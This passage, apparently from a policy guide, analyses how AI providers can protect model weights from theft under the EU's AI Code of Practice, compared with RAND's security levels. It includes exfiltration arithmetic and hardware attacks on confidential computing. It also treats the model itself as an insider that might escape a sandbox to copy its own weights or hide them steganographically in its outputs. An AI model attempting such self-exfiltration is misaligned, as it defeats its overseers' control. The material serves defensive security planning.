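- **Network.** The company trains and uses its models on a network with no outside connections. The weights stay in inner enclaves that run only tested and signed code, and a physical limit on outgoing data slows a theft even if other defences fail.
- **Buildings.** The sites follow US rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence, with shielding against leaked signals and at least two authorised people present.
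- **Chips.** AI chips prove their identity, encrypt the data they exchange and keep the weights hidden from the host computer.
- **Staff.** Five sensitivity levels determine how closely the company vets and monitors each person.
- **Supplies.** The company tests hardware for tampering and holds outside data in a separate area until it has screened it for planted attacks.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and they consider reliable detection of malicious data an unsolved research problem. They are also unsure whether anyone can secure long-distance links against states. If not, companies would have to carry large amounts of data between sites on encrypted drives, which might rule out training one model in several places. Current chips also fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the host processor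 for part of their protection, and commercial chips aren't designed to resist physical attacks.

For most providers, the draft's more basic limit is that it does not cover selling a product. Its main use case is a company whose AI is close to doing all of the company's AI research, and a network with no outside connections cannot serve the public. Neither the draft nor RAND's report gives a company that sells access to its best model a complete way to reach SL5, and RAND called for more research into how a company could offer a model to customers and still meet that level.

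### How SL3 entered the Code and left it

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published that March, would have set a minimum security level for all signatories. They would have committed to stopping "well-resourced and motivated non-state-level adversaries", including human and AI insiders, and to meeting "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". A signatory that could reasonably foresee OC4 attackers would have had to pursue stronger measures in line with at least SL4.

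The chairs had presented the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) as a work in progress, and some respondents found its security measures too prescriptive. In response, the chairs set SL3 as the goal and left open how to meet it. Specific measures, such as encrypting weights in storage, became "illustrative examples" of how to reach SL3.

The final Code of July 2025 reversed that arrangement. Signatories now choose which attackers to defend against, but the specific measures are firmer because those in Appendix 4 apply by default. RAND's report appears only in Measure 7.3, as an example of guidance that a provider can be compared against. That measure requires a Model Report to describe how far the provider's security aligns with relevant international standards or such guidance.

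The chairs' statement on the final Code does not explain why SL3 disappeared. It refers only to "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" across the whole chapter. The drafts and RAND's report suggest some possible reasons:

- RAND stated that its benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.
- The drafters had set themselves the principle of avoiding unnecessary proxy metrics, and a numbered level from an outside report could be one.
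- The SL3 benchmark relies partly on US defence requirements, which fit awkwardly into a European code.

These are inferences, and objections from companies may have mattered more than any of them.

*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, applied the Code's third draft to an imaginary developer. The developer had to reach SL3 before developing a model that could carry out state-grade cyberattacks by itself or help non-experts make weapons of mass casualty. For a model that could automate much of AI research, it needed SL4 or higher, although METR acknowledged that nobody had yet developed the measures for this. The final Code lets a provider adopt the same scheme but does not require it.

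The Code is better read as still setting a minimum attacker, although with SL3 deleted it no longer uses RAND's standard for stopping one. A provider could argue that the deletion leaves no minimum at all, but Measure 6.1 names non-state outsiders and insiders, and the strongest of these are the people RAND places in OC3. A security goal that does not cover them would need a very good explanation.

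### Whether a security level can be a legal test

The best argument for using security levels in law is that they specify the attacker, and "adequate" has no definite meaning until someone does. RAND also observed that organisations left to set their own requirements can reach very different ideas of strong security. That may be acceptable when only the company's money is at risk, but here the public would bear much of the harm. With a common level, the AI Office could compare providers and auditors would have a list to check.

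RAND's own warning that the benchmarks are not a compliance regime counts against this. The third draft partly avoided the problem by requiring the SL3 goal, which is to stop OC3, and leaving the benchmark as one way to meet it. But nobody can directly measure whether a system would "likely" stop a crime syndicate. An auditor can check whether a company follows the benchmark, but nobody has shown that following it would stop such a group. Hiring skilled attackers to test the system narrows this gap. A successful attack would show that the defences are inadequate, though a failed one would be weaker evidence that they are adequate.

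Like RAND's levels for training secrets, the security levels rest on expert judgement. Regulators in many fields depend on expert judgement, so this is a weaker objection than it may seem. The quality of the judgement matters more, and it varies by level. RAND's experts broadly agreed about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do, so SL3 is a reasonable basis for a rule. They disagreed so much about what state attackers can do that neither SL4 nor SL5 is a reasonable basis for one.

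Providers may also be unable to reach the higher levels. A law that demanded SL5 today would amount to a ban or go unenforced. SL4 is difficult but not clearly impossible. RAND thought in mid-2024 that confidential computing, a key SL4 measure, was feasible in the near term but not ready for production. But difficulty alone does not make weaker security adequate. Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, signatories may proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable. A provider that cannot reach SL4 should therefore not proceed if any lower level would leave the risk of theft unacceptable.

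The hardest objection to answer is that AI makes weak attackers more capable. RAND defines its classes by people, weeks and dollars, and AI agents change how much work an attacker can do with those resources. One person with $10,000 and capable agents might do work that took ten professionals in 2024. RAND warned that the feasibility of some attacks could change substantially. One reply is to count the agents' work as staff, which would put that person in OC3. This keeps the scale usable, but OC3 attackers would become much more common, and the 2024 benchmarks might no longer stop them. A legal test tied permanently to the 2024 report would grow weaker each year.

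Security levels also cover only part of the duty, because RAND designed them to protect model weights from theft. A provider could meet SL3 and still do too little about poisoned training data.

For these reasons, a security level should be a starting presumption, not the whole test. The AI Office could presume that a systemic-risk model needs to meet at least the SL3 goal, let a provider show that a lower goal is enough or that it can meet SL3 by other means, and ask for stronger security when attackers improve. The final Code does not require this approach, but it does not prevent the AI Office from asking a provider why its goal is lower than SL3.

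### OC3 or OC4 for the example provider

Suppose the example provider's tests show that its model gives non-experts some real help with dangerous tasks but cannot do most AI research by itself. The provider has to choose whether its security goal is to stop OC3 or OC4 attackers.

A goal of stopping OC3 attackers covers the two groups that Measure 6.1 names. Companies can buy or build most of what SL3 requires, and SL3 would also have satisfied the general minimum in the third draft.

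The case for OC4 is that states are likely to want the model. RAND puts many of the world's intelligence agencies in this class, and the top cyber powers can carry out such operations more than 100 times a year. A company with one of the most advanced models cannot credibly claim that none of these agencies is interested. Many of them serve states with no comparable AI industry, so a theft could give those states capabilities they lack. A theft may add little danger in the case of a few countries that could build such a model themselves.

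RAND does not put a price on either level. The main differences for this provider would be as follows.

| Matter | Stopping OC3 | Stopping OC4 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Few people can access the weights, and sensitive actions need more than one approval | The provider also tests employees' integrity and bans unauthorised devices |
| Rented cluster | Separate machines for weights, with security terms in the contract | New hardware and perhaps changes to the building, which the owner must accept |
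| Marketplace copy | The marketplace applies the same protection as the provider | The provider may have to withdraw the copy until the marketplace can meet SL4 |
| Testing | An elite outside team, including tests of insider threats | Specialists who have dealt with intelligence agencies |
| Main cost | Money and some loss of convenience | Slower research, fewer ways to sell the model and a long wait for suitable facilities |

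The rented cluster and the marketplace make it especially difficult to defend against OC4 attackers. The provider cannot rebuild a data centre it does not own, and a thief who steals one poorly protected copy gets the same weights as the original.

The provider should choose OC3 for the current model and commit to OC4 for a more capable successor, as Measure 6.2 permits. The timing must depend on the model's capabilities, not the provider's budget. The provider therefore has to explain why the risk of a state stealing the current model is acceptable for now, and at what point it would become unacceptable. If the provider can't explain this convincingly, it already needs the OC4 goal and must hold the model back until it can meet that goal.

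Some of the work for OC4 should begin at once. RAND advises companies that need to climb several levels quickly to start early on the measures that take longest. For this provider, that means its next cluster contract should require chips that support confidential computing, because it may not be able to change the hardware later.

Its Security Goal could read:

> Our security protects every unpublished version of the model, from the start of training. It is meant to stop crime syndicates, other non-state attackers and insiders, including the model itself, up to RAND's class OC3. We also expect attacks by states. Before we train a model that can do most of our research without supervision, our security will stop standard state operations (OC4). We do not claim to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). We will review this goal every six months and after any serious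 breach.

A company may be reluctant to admit that some attackers would succeed, but the AI Office needs that information to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

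## Choosing controls that keep model weights from being stolen

The example provider's security goal commits it to stopping crime syndicates and insiders, so it needs controls that can stop them. Signatories of the Code start from Appendix 4, which pairs each security objective with a default measure. Eighteen of the 25 objectives, in Appendices 4.1 to 4.4, are about keeping attackers away from the model. The other seven are mostly about checking that the defences work.

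The objectives vary in strictness. In the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, seven of the 18 call for "prevention", such as of unauthorised copying, while eight call only for "reduction" of a risk, such as malware infection. No control prevents anything with certainty, so it is sensible to read "prevention" as stopping the attackers named in the provider's Security Goal.

### Logins, email, portable devices and updates

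Appendix 4.1 covers ordinary company security, which matters because an outside thief often starts with an employee's account or laptop and works towards the weights from there.

The Code's longest measure covers network access. Staff prove their identity with more than a password (multi-factor authentication), each device identifies itself before the network accepts it (the 802.1x standard), and systems check every request, even from inside the office (zero trust). These controls stop someone who has guessed or bought a password, but work less well against someone who tricks an employee into completing the login. RAND (2024) describes a criminal service that gets past multi-factor authentication for $400 a month. An employee may type a code sent by text message into a fake login page, whereas a hardware security key responds only to the genuine site. RAND includes these keys from SL2 upwards,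 but the Code doesn't specify which type of multi-factor authentication to use.

Email filters remove suspicious links and attachments before staff see them, but can't stop fraudulent phone calls. Rules on USB sticks and other removable media prevent malware infections and file leaks if people follow them. The Code's default measure for removable media is only a policy. At SL3, RAND recommends that software enforce such rules wherever possible, for example by disabling USB ports for unapproved devices.

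Software updates fix flaws that attackers already know about. The Code says only that updates should be "regular", whereas RAND's SL3 benchmark suggests installing critical ones within two days on staff devices and seven days on production systems. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years. Updates cannot fix flaws that the software's maker has not yet discovered, so the weights need further protection.

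### Stored and moving weights

Appendix 4.2 begins with a secure register of every device and location that stores model parameters. Copies can end up in unexpected places. Developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI.

A register lists only the copies someone has recorded, so it can look complete when it isn't. Under RAND's SL2 benchmark, companies therefore either block unapproved copies or regularly search their networks for them. The example provider should do both. For each copy, the provider should record the model version, the machine, the person responsible and the reason for keeping it. Few people should be able to read the whole register, because a thief could use it to find the copies.

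The next measure controls access to each device that stores weights and raises an alert if someone copies them to a device the company does not manage. This catches an employee who copies a model to a private laptop. It can miss someone who first moves the files to a managed machine with weaker controls, or who splits and renames them so the software no longer recognises them. An alert may also come too late, because someone with a fast connection can copy out the example provider's whole model in under half an hour, so the system should block the transfer automatically and let staff investigate afterwards.

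**Encryption** protects weights in storage and in transit. The Code sets a minimum of 256-bit security, at which a machine trying a billion billion keys a second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all. Attackers therefore try to steal the key instead. By default, the Code requires keys to be kept on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip, so someone who steals only the disk can't read the data. The TPM can also withhold the key if the computer has started with altered software.

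Because a TPM belongs to one machine and a large model runs on many, the provider also needs a central service that controls which machines may decrypt the weights. If that service gives keys to anyone with an administrator's password, the TPMs add little protection. Encryption no longer protects the weights once an approved machine has decrypted them, because an intruder who controls that machine can read them too.

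The Code says that weights should be "always encrypted" in transport and storage "as appropriate", which leaves some doubt about how strict this measure is. A provider that leaves a copy unencrypted should expect the AI Office to ask why that was appropriate.

The Code also says providers should decrypt weights only for legitimate use and only into **non-persistent memory**, which loses its contents when the power goes off. This stops a thief from finding a readable copy in a temporary file after the model has finished running. The protection fails if the operating system writes memory to disk, as many do when a program crashes or memory runs short, so engineers have to turn those features off on every machine that loads the weights. An administrator may still be able to read the memory of a running machine, which is why the Code adds confidential computing "as appropriate".

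The last measure in this group restricts entry to data centres and other sensitive workplaces, with regular inspections for unauthorised people and devices. It protects against someone who plugs in a drive or walks out with a disk. It is weaker against people who have a good reason to be there, such as repair technicians. RAND's SL3 benchmark is more specific than the Code, suggesting hourly sweeps for intruders, monthly searches for devices, and two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route to the machines.

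### Interfaces that reach the weights

Researchers seldom need a copy of a model's files to train, test or study it. Appendix 4.3 covers interfaces, the Code's term for the software that lets them work on the weights.

Only people and programs that need access to the model weights should have it. The provider authorises each one explicitly, enforces this with multi-factor authentication and reviews the list at least every six months. The reviews remove unneeded accounts, which are useful to a thief because nobody watches them. But an engineer who changes teams the day after a review could keep access for half a year, so the provider should also remove access whenever someone changes jobs.

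Multi-factor authentication only verifies a person's identity and does not stop them from misusing their access. To prevent that, the provider needs multiparty authorisation, in which a second person must approve the action, although the Code does not require this control.

The Code also calls for a security team to review each interface for flaws and leaks, "and/or" for automated reviews to the highest standard the provider uses for other sensitive code. This wording allows a provider to rely on automated review alone. That is a weakness, because automated tools are good at finding familiar programming errors but may miss a function that works as intended and still exposes the weights. RAND gives the example of code that returns a single weight on request. It looks harmless, but a user can run it repeatedly until they have every weight. The example provider should have a person review any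 interface that returns more than the model's ordinary answers.

Some researchers need freer access, and the Code has providers limit how many people have it. RAND suggests two ways to provide such access more safely. Researchers can run any code on a server that releases very little data, or work in a room with no network connection and no storage devices allowed in or out. RAND warns that many existing workflows, including popular software for studying how models work internally, need full access to the weights and fit neither arrangement. For the example provider, this may be the most disruptive part of the appendix.

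### What output limits can achieve

The Code gives output rate limiting as an example of how to harden an interface. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains the principle that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network, whatever method they used.

The example provider's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Dividing that by the speed of a connection gives the shortest time it would take to steal them over it. However, thieves may not need the full files. RAND notes that models still work fairly well with four bits per weight, which would reduce this model to half a terabyte.

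| Limit on outgoing data | Full copy (2 terabytes) | Four-bit copy (0.5 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 32 megabits a second | 5.8 days | 1.4 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days |
| 5 kilobits a second | About 100 years | About 25 years |

If the provider's customers together receive a million tokens a second, at four bytes per token, the service sends out 4 megabytes, or 32 megabits, a second. A cap on the whole service cannot be lower than this without cutting customers off, but a thief could still extract the weights at this rate in about six days. Customers would soon notice a thief who used the entire allowance, since the stolen data would replace every genuine answer, but using a tenth of it would take only 58 days, or about two weeks for the four-bit copy.

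Even the four-bit figure may make theft look harder than it is. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that compression designed for theft could cut the time needed to steal a model's weights from months to days. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of their size in memory. It adds that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities.

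Strict limits therefore belong on connections that carry little legitimate data. A researcher who runs experiments on the weights usually needs only some results and charts. For servers where researchers can run their own code, RAND gives the example of limiting the total data sent out each year to less than 1% of the weights' size. For this provider, 1% is 20 gigabytes a year, or an average of about 5 kilobits a second.

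The limit has to cover all researchers together. RAND also suggests that each approved researcher could have a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. Fifty full quotas would total 600 gigabytes a year, more than a four-bit copy of this model. The example provider would instead have to divide its 20 gigabytes among its researchers.

Customer traffic needs a separate outbound route that carries only the model's answers. Rate limits on each account slow theft through this route, but only if an attacker cannot open many accounts. At 100 tokens a second per account, an attacker would need about 158 years to receive the full weights through one account, but 58 days through 1,000 accounts. Rate limits therefore depend on identity checks and on monitoring for patterns across accounts.

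A separate device should enforce each limit, because an intruder who controls the model's servers can switch off a limit that runs on them. RAND introduces hardware limits at SL4, where it suggests capping all outgoing connections at perhaps 5% of the weights' size per year. Under that cap, the example provider could send about 800 tokens a second instead of a million, which is too few to run its present service.

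That figure may help to explain why RAND's experts disagreed about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The first view fits limits on the connection researchers use, while the second fits limits on the connection customers use.

Compression could make limits on customer traffic more useful. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that ordinary text compresses much better than weights do. If the provider could shrink its answers tenfold before they left the protected network, it could lower the cap tenfold too, and a full copy of the weights would take 58 days to leave instead of six.

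The other approach is to check the model's answers. An attacker who controls a model's servers can hide pieces of the weights in normal-looking text, a technique called steganography. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes a defence in which a separate, trusted server recalculates what the model should have written. The server can do this because a model's choice of words depends on its weights, the prompt and a random number that the provider can record. Small differences between machines still cause some variation, so the method measures how likely each token was and flags any that are too unlikely.

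In tests on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, the best result cut the share of traffic that could carry hidden data to under 0.5%. For a 1-terabyte model on a service that sends out about that much data each day, Rinberg and colleagues estimate that a theft would take more than 200 days instead of one. The same reduction would extend the example provider's six days to over three years. Nobody has shown that the reduction would hold for a model 30 times larger than the biggest one tested. The method also offers no protection if the attacker controls the checking server too.

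Output limits mainly slow down theft, which gives staff time to stop it. In one day at the customer rate, a thief could take 17% of the full weights or 69% of a four-bit copy, so the provider needs staff on duty who can cut the connection within hours without waiting for a manager's approval. Network limits don't prevent someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

### Insiders, including the model

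Appendix 4.4 treats both staff and AI models as possible insiders. Its first measure is a background check on employees and contractors who have, or could reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or the systems that control access to them. A check can reveal a false identity or a relevant criminal record, but it can't predict whether an honest employee will later fall into debt or come under pressure from a foreign government. RAND's SL3 benchmark therefore includes repeat screening every six months for people with access to weights or other sensitive systems. European privacy and employment law may restrict such checks, so the provider should get legal advice in each country before copying an American programme.

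Training helps staff recognise and report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data. This supports the training, though most cases had no such warning on record.

For models, the default measure is a **sandbox**, such as a virtual machine in which an AI agent runs the code it writes. A model normally cannot access its own weights as files, so to copy itself it would have to get from its tools to where the weights are stored. A sandbox fails if its software has a flaw or if it is connected to a system the model could use to reach the weights.

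It is easy to make this mistake with login details. If an engineer lets a coding agent use their account, the agent may be able to reach everything the engineer can, and the sandbox does little to contain it. The example provider should give each agent its own account with the fewest possible permissions and no access to stored weights or encryption keys.

The final measure is to check training data for tampering. The provider can calculate a digital fingerprint of each data set on approval and compare it with a new one before training. Any change to the data changes the fingerprint, so the check can detect an employee's alterations after approval, but not poisoned text that was already there. Finding that text requires searching for unusual patterns, and Thiergart and colleagues consider reliable detection an unsolved problem.

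This measure is also narrower than its objective, which covers sabotage of the model's "use" as well as its training. Checking training data does not protect against later changes to the finished weights or the program that runs them. RAND suggests keeping a read-only master copy of security-critical software and frequently comparing running systems with it. The provider can do the same for its weights and safety filters.

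### Replacing a default measure

Under Measure 6.2, a signatory can replace a default measure, for instance because its digital infrastructure works differently, as long as the replacement achieves the same objective. The signatory must explain in its Model Report how the replacement does this. To test a replacement, the signatory can list the attacks that the default would stop and check that the replacement stops them too.

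If the example provider cannot control the TPMs in its rented servers, it could keep its keys in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices for storing keys. The modules would unlock the weights only for approved machines. A stolen disk would still be unreadable, and the keys would never be stored in an ordinary file. This substitution should be acceptable if the provider also checks that each machine is running approved software, as a TPM can.

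Suppose a provider leaves its stored weights unencrypted because the data centre has guards and locked doors. This substitution doesn't meet the objective of preventing unauthorised access to weights in transport and at rest. Guards may stop a burglar, but even good ones won't stop an intruder who gets in over the network or a technician who takes away a faulty disk.

A provider can sometimes choose a different control without deviating from the Code's default measures. For example, the Code introduces output rate limiting with the words "methods such as", making it only an example of how to harden an interface, so another effective method would also satisfy the default measure. The provider should still explain that choice in its Model Report.

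### Where RAND's benchmark goes further

The Code's glossary describes non-state external threats in almost the same terms as RAND's class OC3. Both describe ten experienced professionals with a budget of up to 1 million (euros in the Code, dollars in RAND's class). This strongly supports the view that the final Code still specifies a minimum attacker, and it makes RAND's SL3 benchmark the natural comparison for Appendix 4.

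| Matter | Appendices 4.1 to 4.4 | RAND's SL3 benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Explicit authorisation and multi-factor authentication | Two people for changes to sensitive code; several, including a key executive, for a full copy of the weights |
| People with freer access | A limited number | 100 with limited output, 50 on an isolated network, 20 able to make copies |
| Staff screening | A background check | Repeated every six months for people with access |
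| Machines that hold weights | No rule against sharing them with other uses | Reserved for weights and the data that protects them |
| Suppliers | No specific measure | Security to match the company's own if they could reach sensitive material |
| Overall design | No requirement for layers | Two independent layers, each able to hold if the other fails |

The most serious gap is the lack of multiparty authorisation. A provider could adopt every default measure in these four appendices and still let one administrator copy the entire model without anyone else's approval, as long as the copy went to a managed device. The appendices also do not expressly require a log of who has accessed the weights, though RAND includes one even at SL1.

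Appendix 4 is stricter than SL3 in a few places. RAND's benchmarks don't include confidential computing until SL4, and they don't include a check on training data at any level. Still, a provider that wants to stop OC3 attackers will probably need most of the measures in the table's right-hand column.

### Whether the list is too prescriptive or too thin

Naming particular technologies, such as TPMs and 802.1x, is risky because they may not suit some companies and better tools may replace them. RAND warns that an overly prescriptive framework can draw attention away from an organisation's own security needs. For example, a provider might spend months securing a sales office's network while leaving a dangerous research interface unreviewed.

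The right to substitute other measures answers most of this objection. There is also some evidence that the Code's approach was already familiar to the industry. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety and security measures in the Code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies, and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. But this shows only what companies had written, and the comparison covered the whole safety and security section, not just the controls on weights.

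CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that the final chapter went far beyond current industry practice. Its analysis mainly covered how companies assess risk, so it doesn't show that the security controls are unusually demanding. The two findings are also compatible, because a company can mention a practice in a policy document but carry it out poorly.

The opposite complaint is that the list is too thin. It often uses "regular" or "as appropriate" where an engineer needs a number, and it leaves out several controls that RAND's experts considered necessary against the attackers the Code describes. It also focuses on parameters and offers little protection for the training secrets that RAND studied.

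Fixed numbers would quickly become outdated, and the Security Goal already requires signatories to add whatever is missing. This is a good legal defence of the Code, but it works only if someone checks what signatories do. CSET points out that they only have to publish summaries of their reports, and only in limited circumstances. Outsiders will therefore rarely be able to tell whether "regular" means weekly or yearly, so the AI Office will have to find out.

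The complaint that the Code is too thin is therefore the more serious one. A provider can replace a measure it finds too rigid, but the AI Office has no figure in the Code to cite when a provider's updates are slow or too many people can copy the weights. The example provider can avoid disputes over this by putting its own figures in its Model Report: critical updates installed within two days on staff devices and seven days on production systems, no more than 20 people able to copy the weights, two approvals for every full copy, and at most 20 gigabytes a year leaving the research servers.

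## Securing computers the provider does not own

The example provider can set its own rules for updates, approvals and outgoing data, but other companies own the machines that hold its weights. At the rented cluster and the cloud marketplace, people who do not work for the provider guard the buildings, replace broken parts and administer some of the software.

### Who is responsible for what

The provider's duty extends to rented machines, because Article 55(1)(d) covers the physical infrastructure "of the model", whoever owns it. The cloud or data-centre company that runs the machines (the host) has no such duty. It may have its own duties under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law, but they do not replace the provider's.

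Commitment 6 of the Code is less clear. In the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, signatories commit to protecting "their models and their physical infrastructure". The second "their" could refer to the signatories, which would let one argue that the commitment covers only machines it owns, or equally to the models, which would match the Act. Appendix 4.2 supports the second reading, because it requires a register of "all devices and locations" that store parameters, without excepting rented ones. Measure 6.2 lets a provider choose different controls because of its "digital infrastructure", so renting can justify meeting an objective in another way, but not ignoring it.

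Neither text specifies how thoroughly a provider must check its host, or what happens if a breach is entirely the host's fault. Fines require intention or negligence, so a provider that chose its host carefully, asked for evidence and followed up on problems would have a reasonable defence, and a much stronger one than a provider that accepted the host's standard terms without asking who could open the servers. The host can agree to pay compensation for a breach, but the legal duty stays with the provider.

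Cloud companies often call the way they divide security work with customers "shared responsibility". The cloud company secures the buildings, the hardware and the software that divides machines among customers, while each customer secures its own programs, accounts and data. This division is sensible, but under the Act the model provider is answerable for all of these tasks.

### Three hosting arrangements

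In a rented training cluster, the provider installs its own software and controls most of the accounts, but the host's technicians can still reach the hardware. If the provider rents virtual machines instead of whole servers, the host's administrators also control the software that runs those machines.

A copy of a model offered through a cloud marketplace usually gives the host more control, since the cloud company may load the weights and run the service itself. Microsoft Azure's Confidential AI Inferencing is one way to limit that control. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how Azure runs a language model inside a protected virtual machine and provides a policy that lists the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions. Anyone can verify the service against this policy. Anthropic has published a similar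 approach, which also aims to keep prompts and answers private.

A provider may also place weights in a customer's own data centre, for example because a ministry will not send its data elsewhere. The provider then needs to protect its weights from the customer, which in turn wants to keep its data from the provider. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) discusses an early answer, a 2021 system called MLCapsule, which ran a model in an isolated environment on the user's device. This kept the user's inputs local and protected the provider's parameters.

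The customer's data centre is the hardest of these places to defend because the customer, who might want the weights, also controls the building. A state customer may have attackers in class OC4 or OC5. The example provider aims to stop OC3 attackers, so it should not put its best model there. It could instead offer a version weaker than some downloadable model, since Commitment 6 does not cover such versions.

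### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing aims to protect weights in a running machine's memory, where the host's administrators could otherwise read them. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that this protection usually relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer that encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only for computation.

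For the example provider, the process would work as follows:

1. The provider prepares the software that will run the model and records its digital fingerprint.
2. The host starts this software in a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system never holds.
3. The processor takes a fingerprint of the software as it starts and signs a report containing it. The signing key comes from a secret inside the chip, and the chip's manufacturer certifies that key.
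4. The provider's key service, which runs outside the host's control, checks the signature, the processor's security updates and the fingerprint.
5. The key service also checks that its encrypted connection ends inside the environment that the report describes. Otherwise an attacker could show it a genuine report from one machine and receive the key on another.
6. If every check succeeds, the key service releases the key, and the software decrypts the weights inside the protected memory.

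If any check fails, the weights stay encrypted. An administrator who copies the disk or the virtual machine's memory gets only unreadable data.

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and at least one early design left these outside the protected area, which exposed the weights. Nvidia's confidential mode now brings them inside it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how the GPU starts in a protected state, encrypts its traffic to and from the main processor, and produces its own attestation report. The key service should therefore require valid reports from both the main processor and the GPU.

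According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 GPU does not encrypt its own memory or the fast NVLink connections to other GPUs, so H100s have to exchange protected data through the main processor. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts both.

Even the Blackwell server that Asad and Grunseid tested could not hold the example provider's full model. Its eight GPUs have 183 gigabytes of usable memory each, or about 1.5 terabytes in total, and the weights take up 2 terabytes. The provider could make the model fit by storing each parameter in one byte instead of two, or could spread it over two such servers.

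Connections between servers are much slower in confidential mode. Normally a network card can move data directly into a GPU's memory, but confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the main processors at both ends. *Confidential LLM Inference* gives a limit of 3 gigabytes a second for cloud H100s in this mode, compared with 40 without it. The slowdown is a serious obstacle to training on a large cluster. A new standard, TDISP, would bring network cards inside the protected area, but Asad and Grunseid say their system does not yet have the necessary hardware and driver support.

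### What it costs in speed

Published measurements of the output a system loses to confidential computing range from almost nothing to more than a third. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested a machine rented from Google Cloud, and *Confidential LLM Inference* tested one from Azure.

| Test | Cost of confidential mode | Source |
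|---|---|---|
| One H100, model with 7 billion parameters | About 4% to 8% less output | *Confidential LLM Inference* |
| One H100, models with 7 and 30 billion parameters | 15% and 17% less output; answers start 22% and 28% later | Wang and colleagues |
| Four or eight Blackwell GPUs, well-configured software | About 1.5% or 3% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| One Blackwell GPU, unmodified software | 34% to 39% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
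| Training on eight Blackwell GPUs | Steps take about 11% to 13% longer, or 24% longer with 8-bit numbers | Asad and Grunseid |

Wang and colleagues report their loss of output as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide it by the lower, protected speed. This gives the extra capacity a provider needs to serve the same customers. They suggest reserving 15% to 25% as a starting point for similar machines.

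Much of the range comes from differences in software. With the unmodified software, the GPU waits while each new token travels back to the main processor over the encrypted connection. Moving this copying to the background removed nearly all of the loss on a single GPU. Making up for a 3% loss requires about 3% more machines, while making up for a 39% loss requires 64% more. The loss also depends on the length of the answers. In one series of tests on eight GPUs, it fell from 14% for answers of 256 tokens to 1% for answers of 2,048.

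Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which probably has a commercial interest in low figures, and they did not test whether the protection holds. Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot, which checks start-up software, turned off. Neither study measured training across several servers, the case for which the example provider most needs figures.

### What attestation cannot show

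In 2025, researchers demonstrated attacks, including TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that let an attacker with physical access to a server extract secrets from its protected environments. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that on Intel's systems these secrets can include the key that signs attestation reports, so an attacker could forge a report. SecurityWeek reported that TEE.fail also defeats the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, which depends on the main processor. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to resist attacks that require physical access. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

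Some attacks do not require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract a root secret from an older generation of AMD server processors. The provider's key service should therefore accept only processor models on an approved list, and the provider should be able to remove a processor model within hours.

Attestation also does not establish who manages a machine. An attacker could tamper with a server at home and present it as part of the host's data centre. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that confidential virtual machines implicitly rely on the cloud company, which the attestation report does not identify. Sakurai proposes that the host sign a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its processors, which the customer then compares with the identifier in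 the attestation report. The prototype added about 5 milliseconds to each check. Intel offers a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD has one intended for cloud companies.

These certificates don't protect against the host's own technicians. The provider uses confidential computing to avoid trusting the host's staff, but the protection works only if the host keeps people from tampering with the servers. Confidential computing is still worth having, because without it any administrator with remote access might be able to copy the weights. To get around it, an attacker usually needs time alone with an open server, which guards and cameras can watch for.

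A valid report also does not mean that the approved software is safe. The key service will release the key even if that software has a flaw that leaks weights. Thiergart and colleagues add that current GPUs cannot stop someone from combining individually permitted operations to extract data. So the provider still needs the code reviews and output limits that protect its other interfaces.

### When confidential computing is "appropriate"

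Appendix 4.2 of the Code calls for "implementing confidential computing as appropriate". The words "as appropriate" apply only to the measure, not to the objective of preventing unauthorised access to parameters during use, so a signatory that decides against confidential computing must meet that objective in some other way.

The Model Report must explain how the provider's security meets its goal, and the AI Office will want to know who can read the weights in memory. Because the measure leaves room for judgement, a provider could fairly argue that its decision is not a deviation from the Code and needs no special justification, but this would save it little work.

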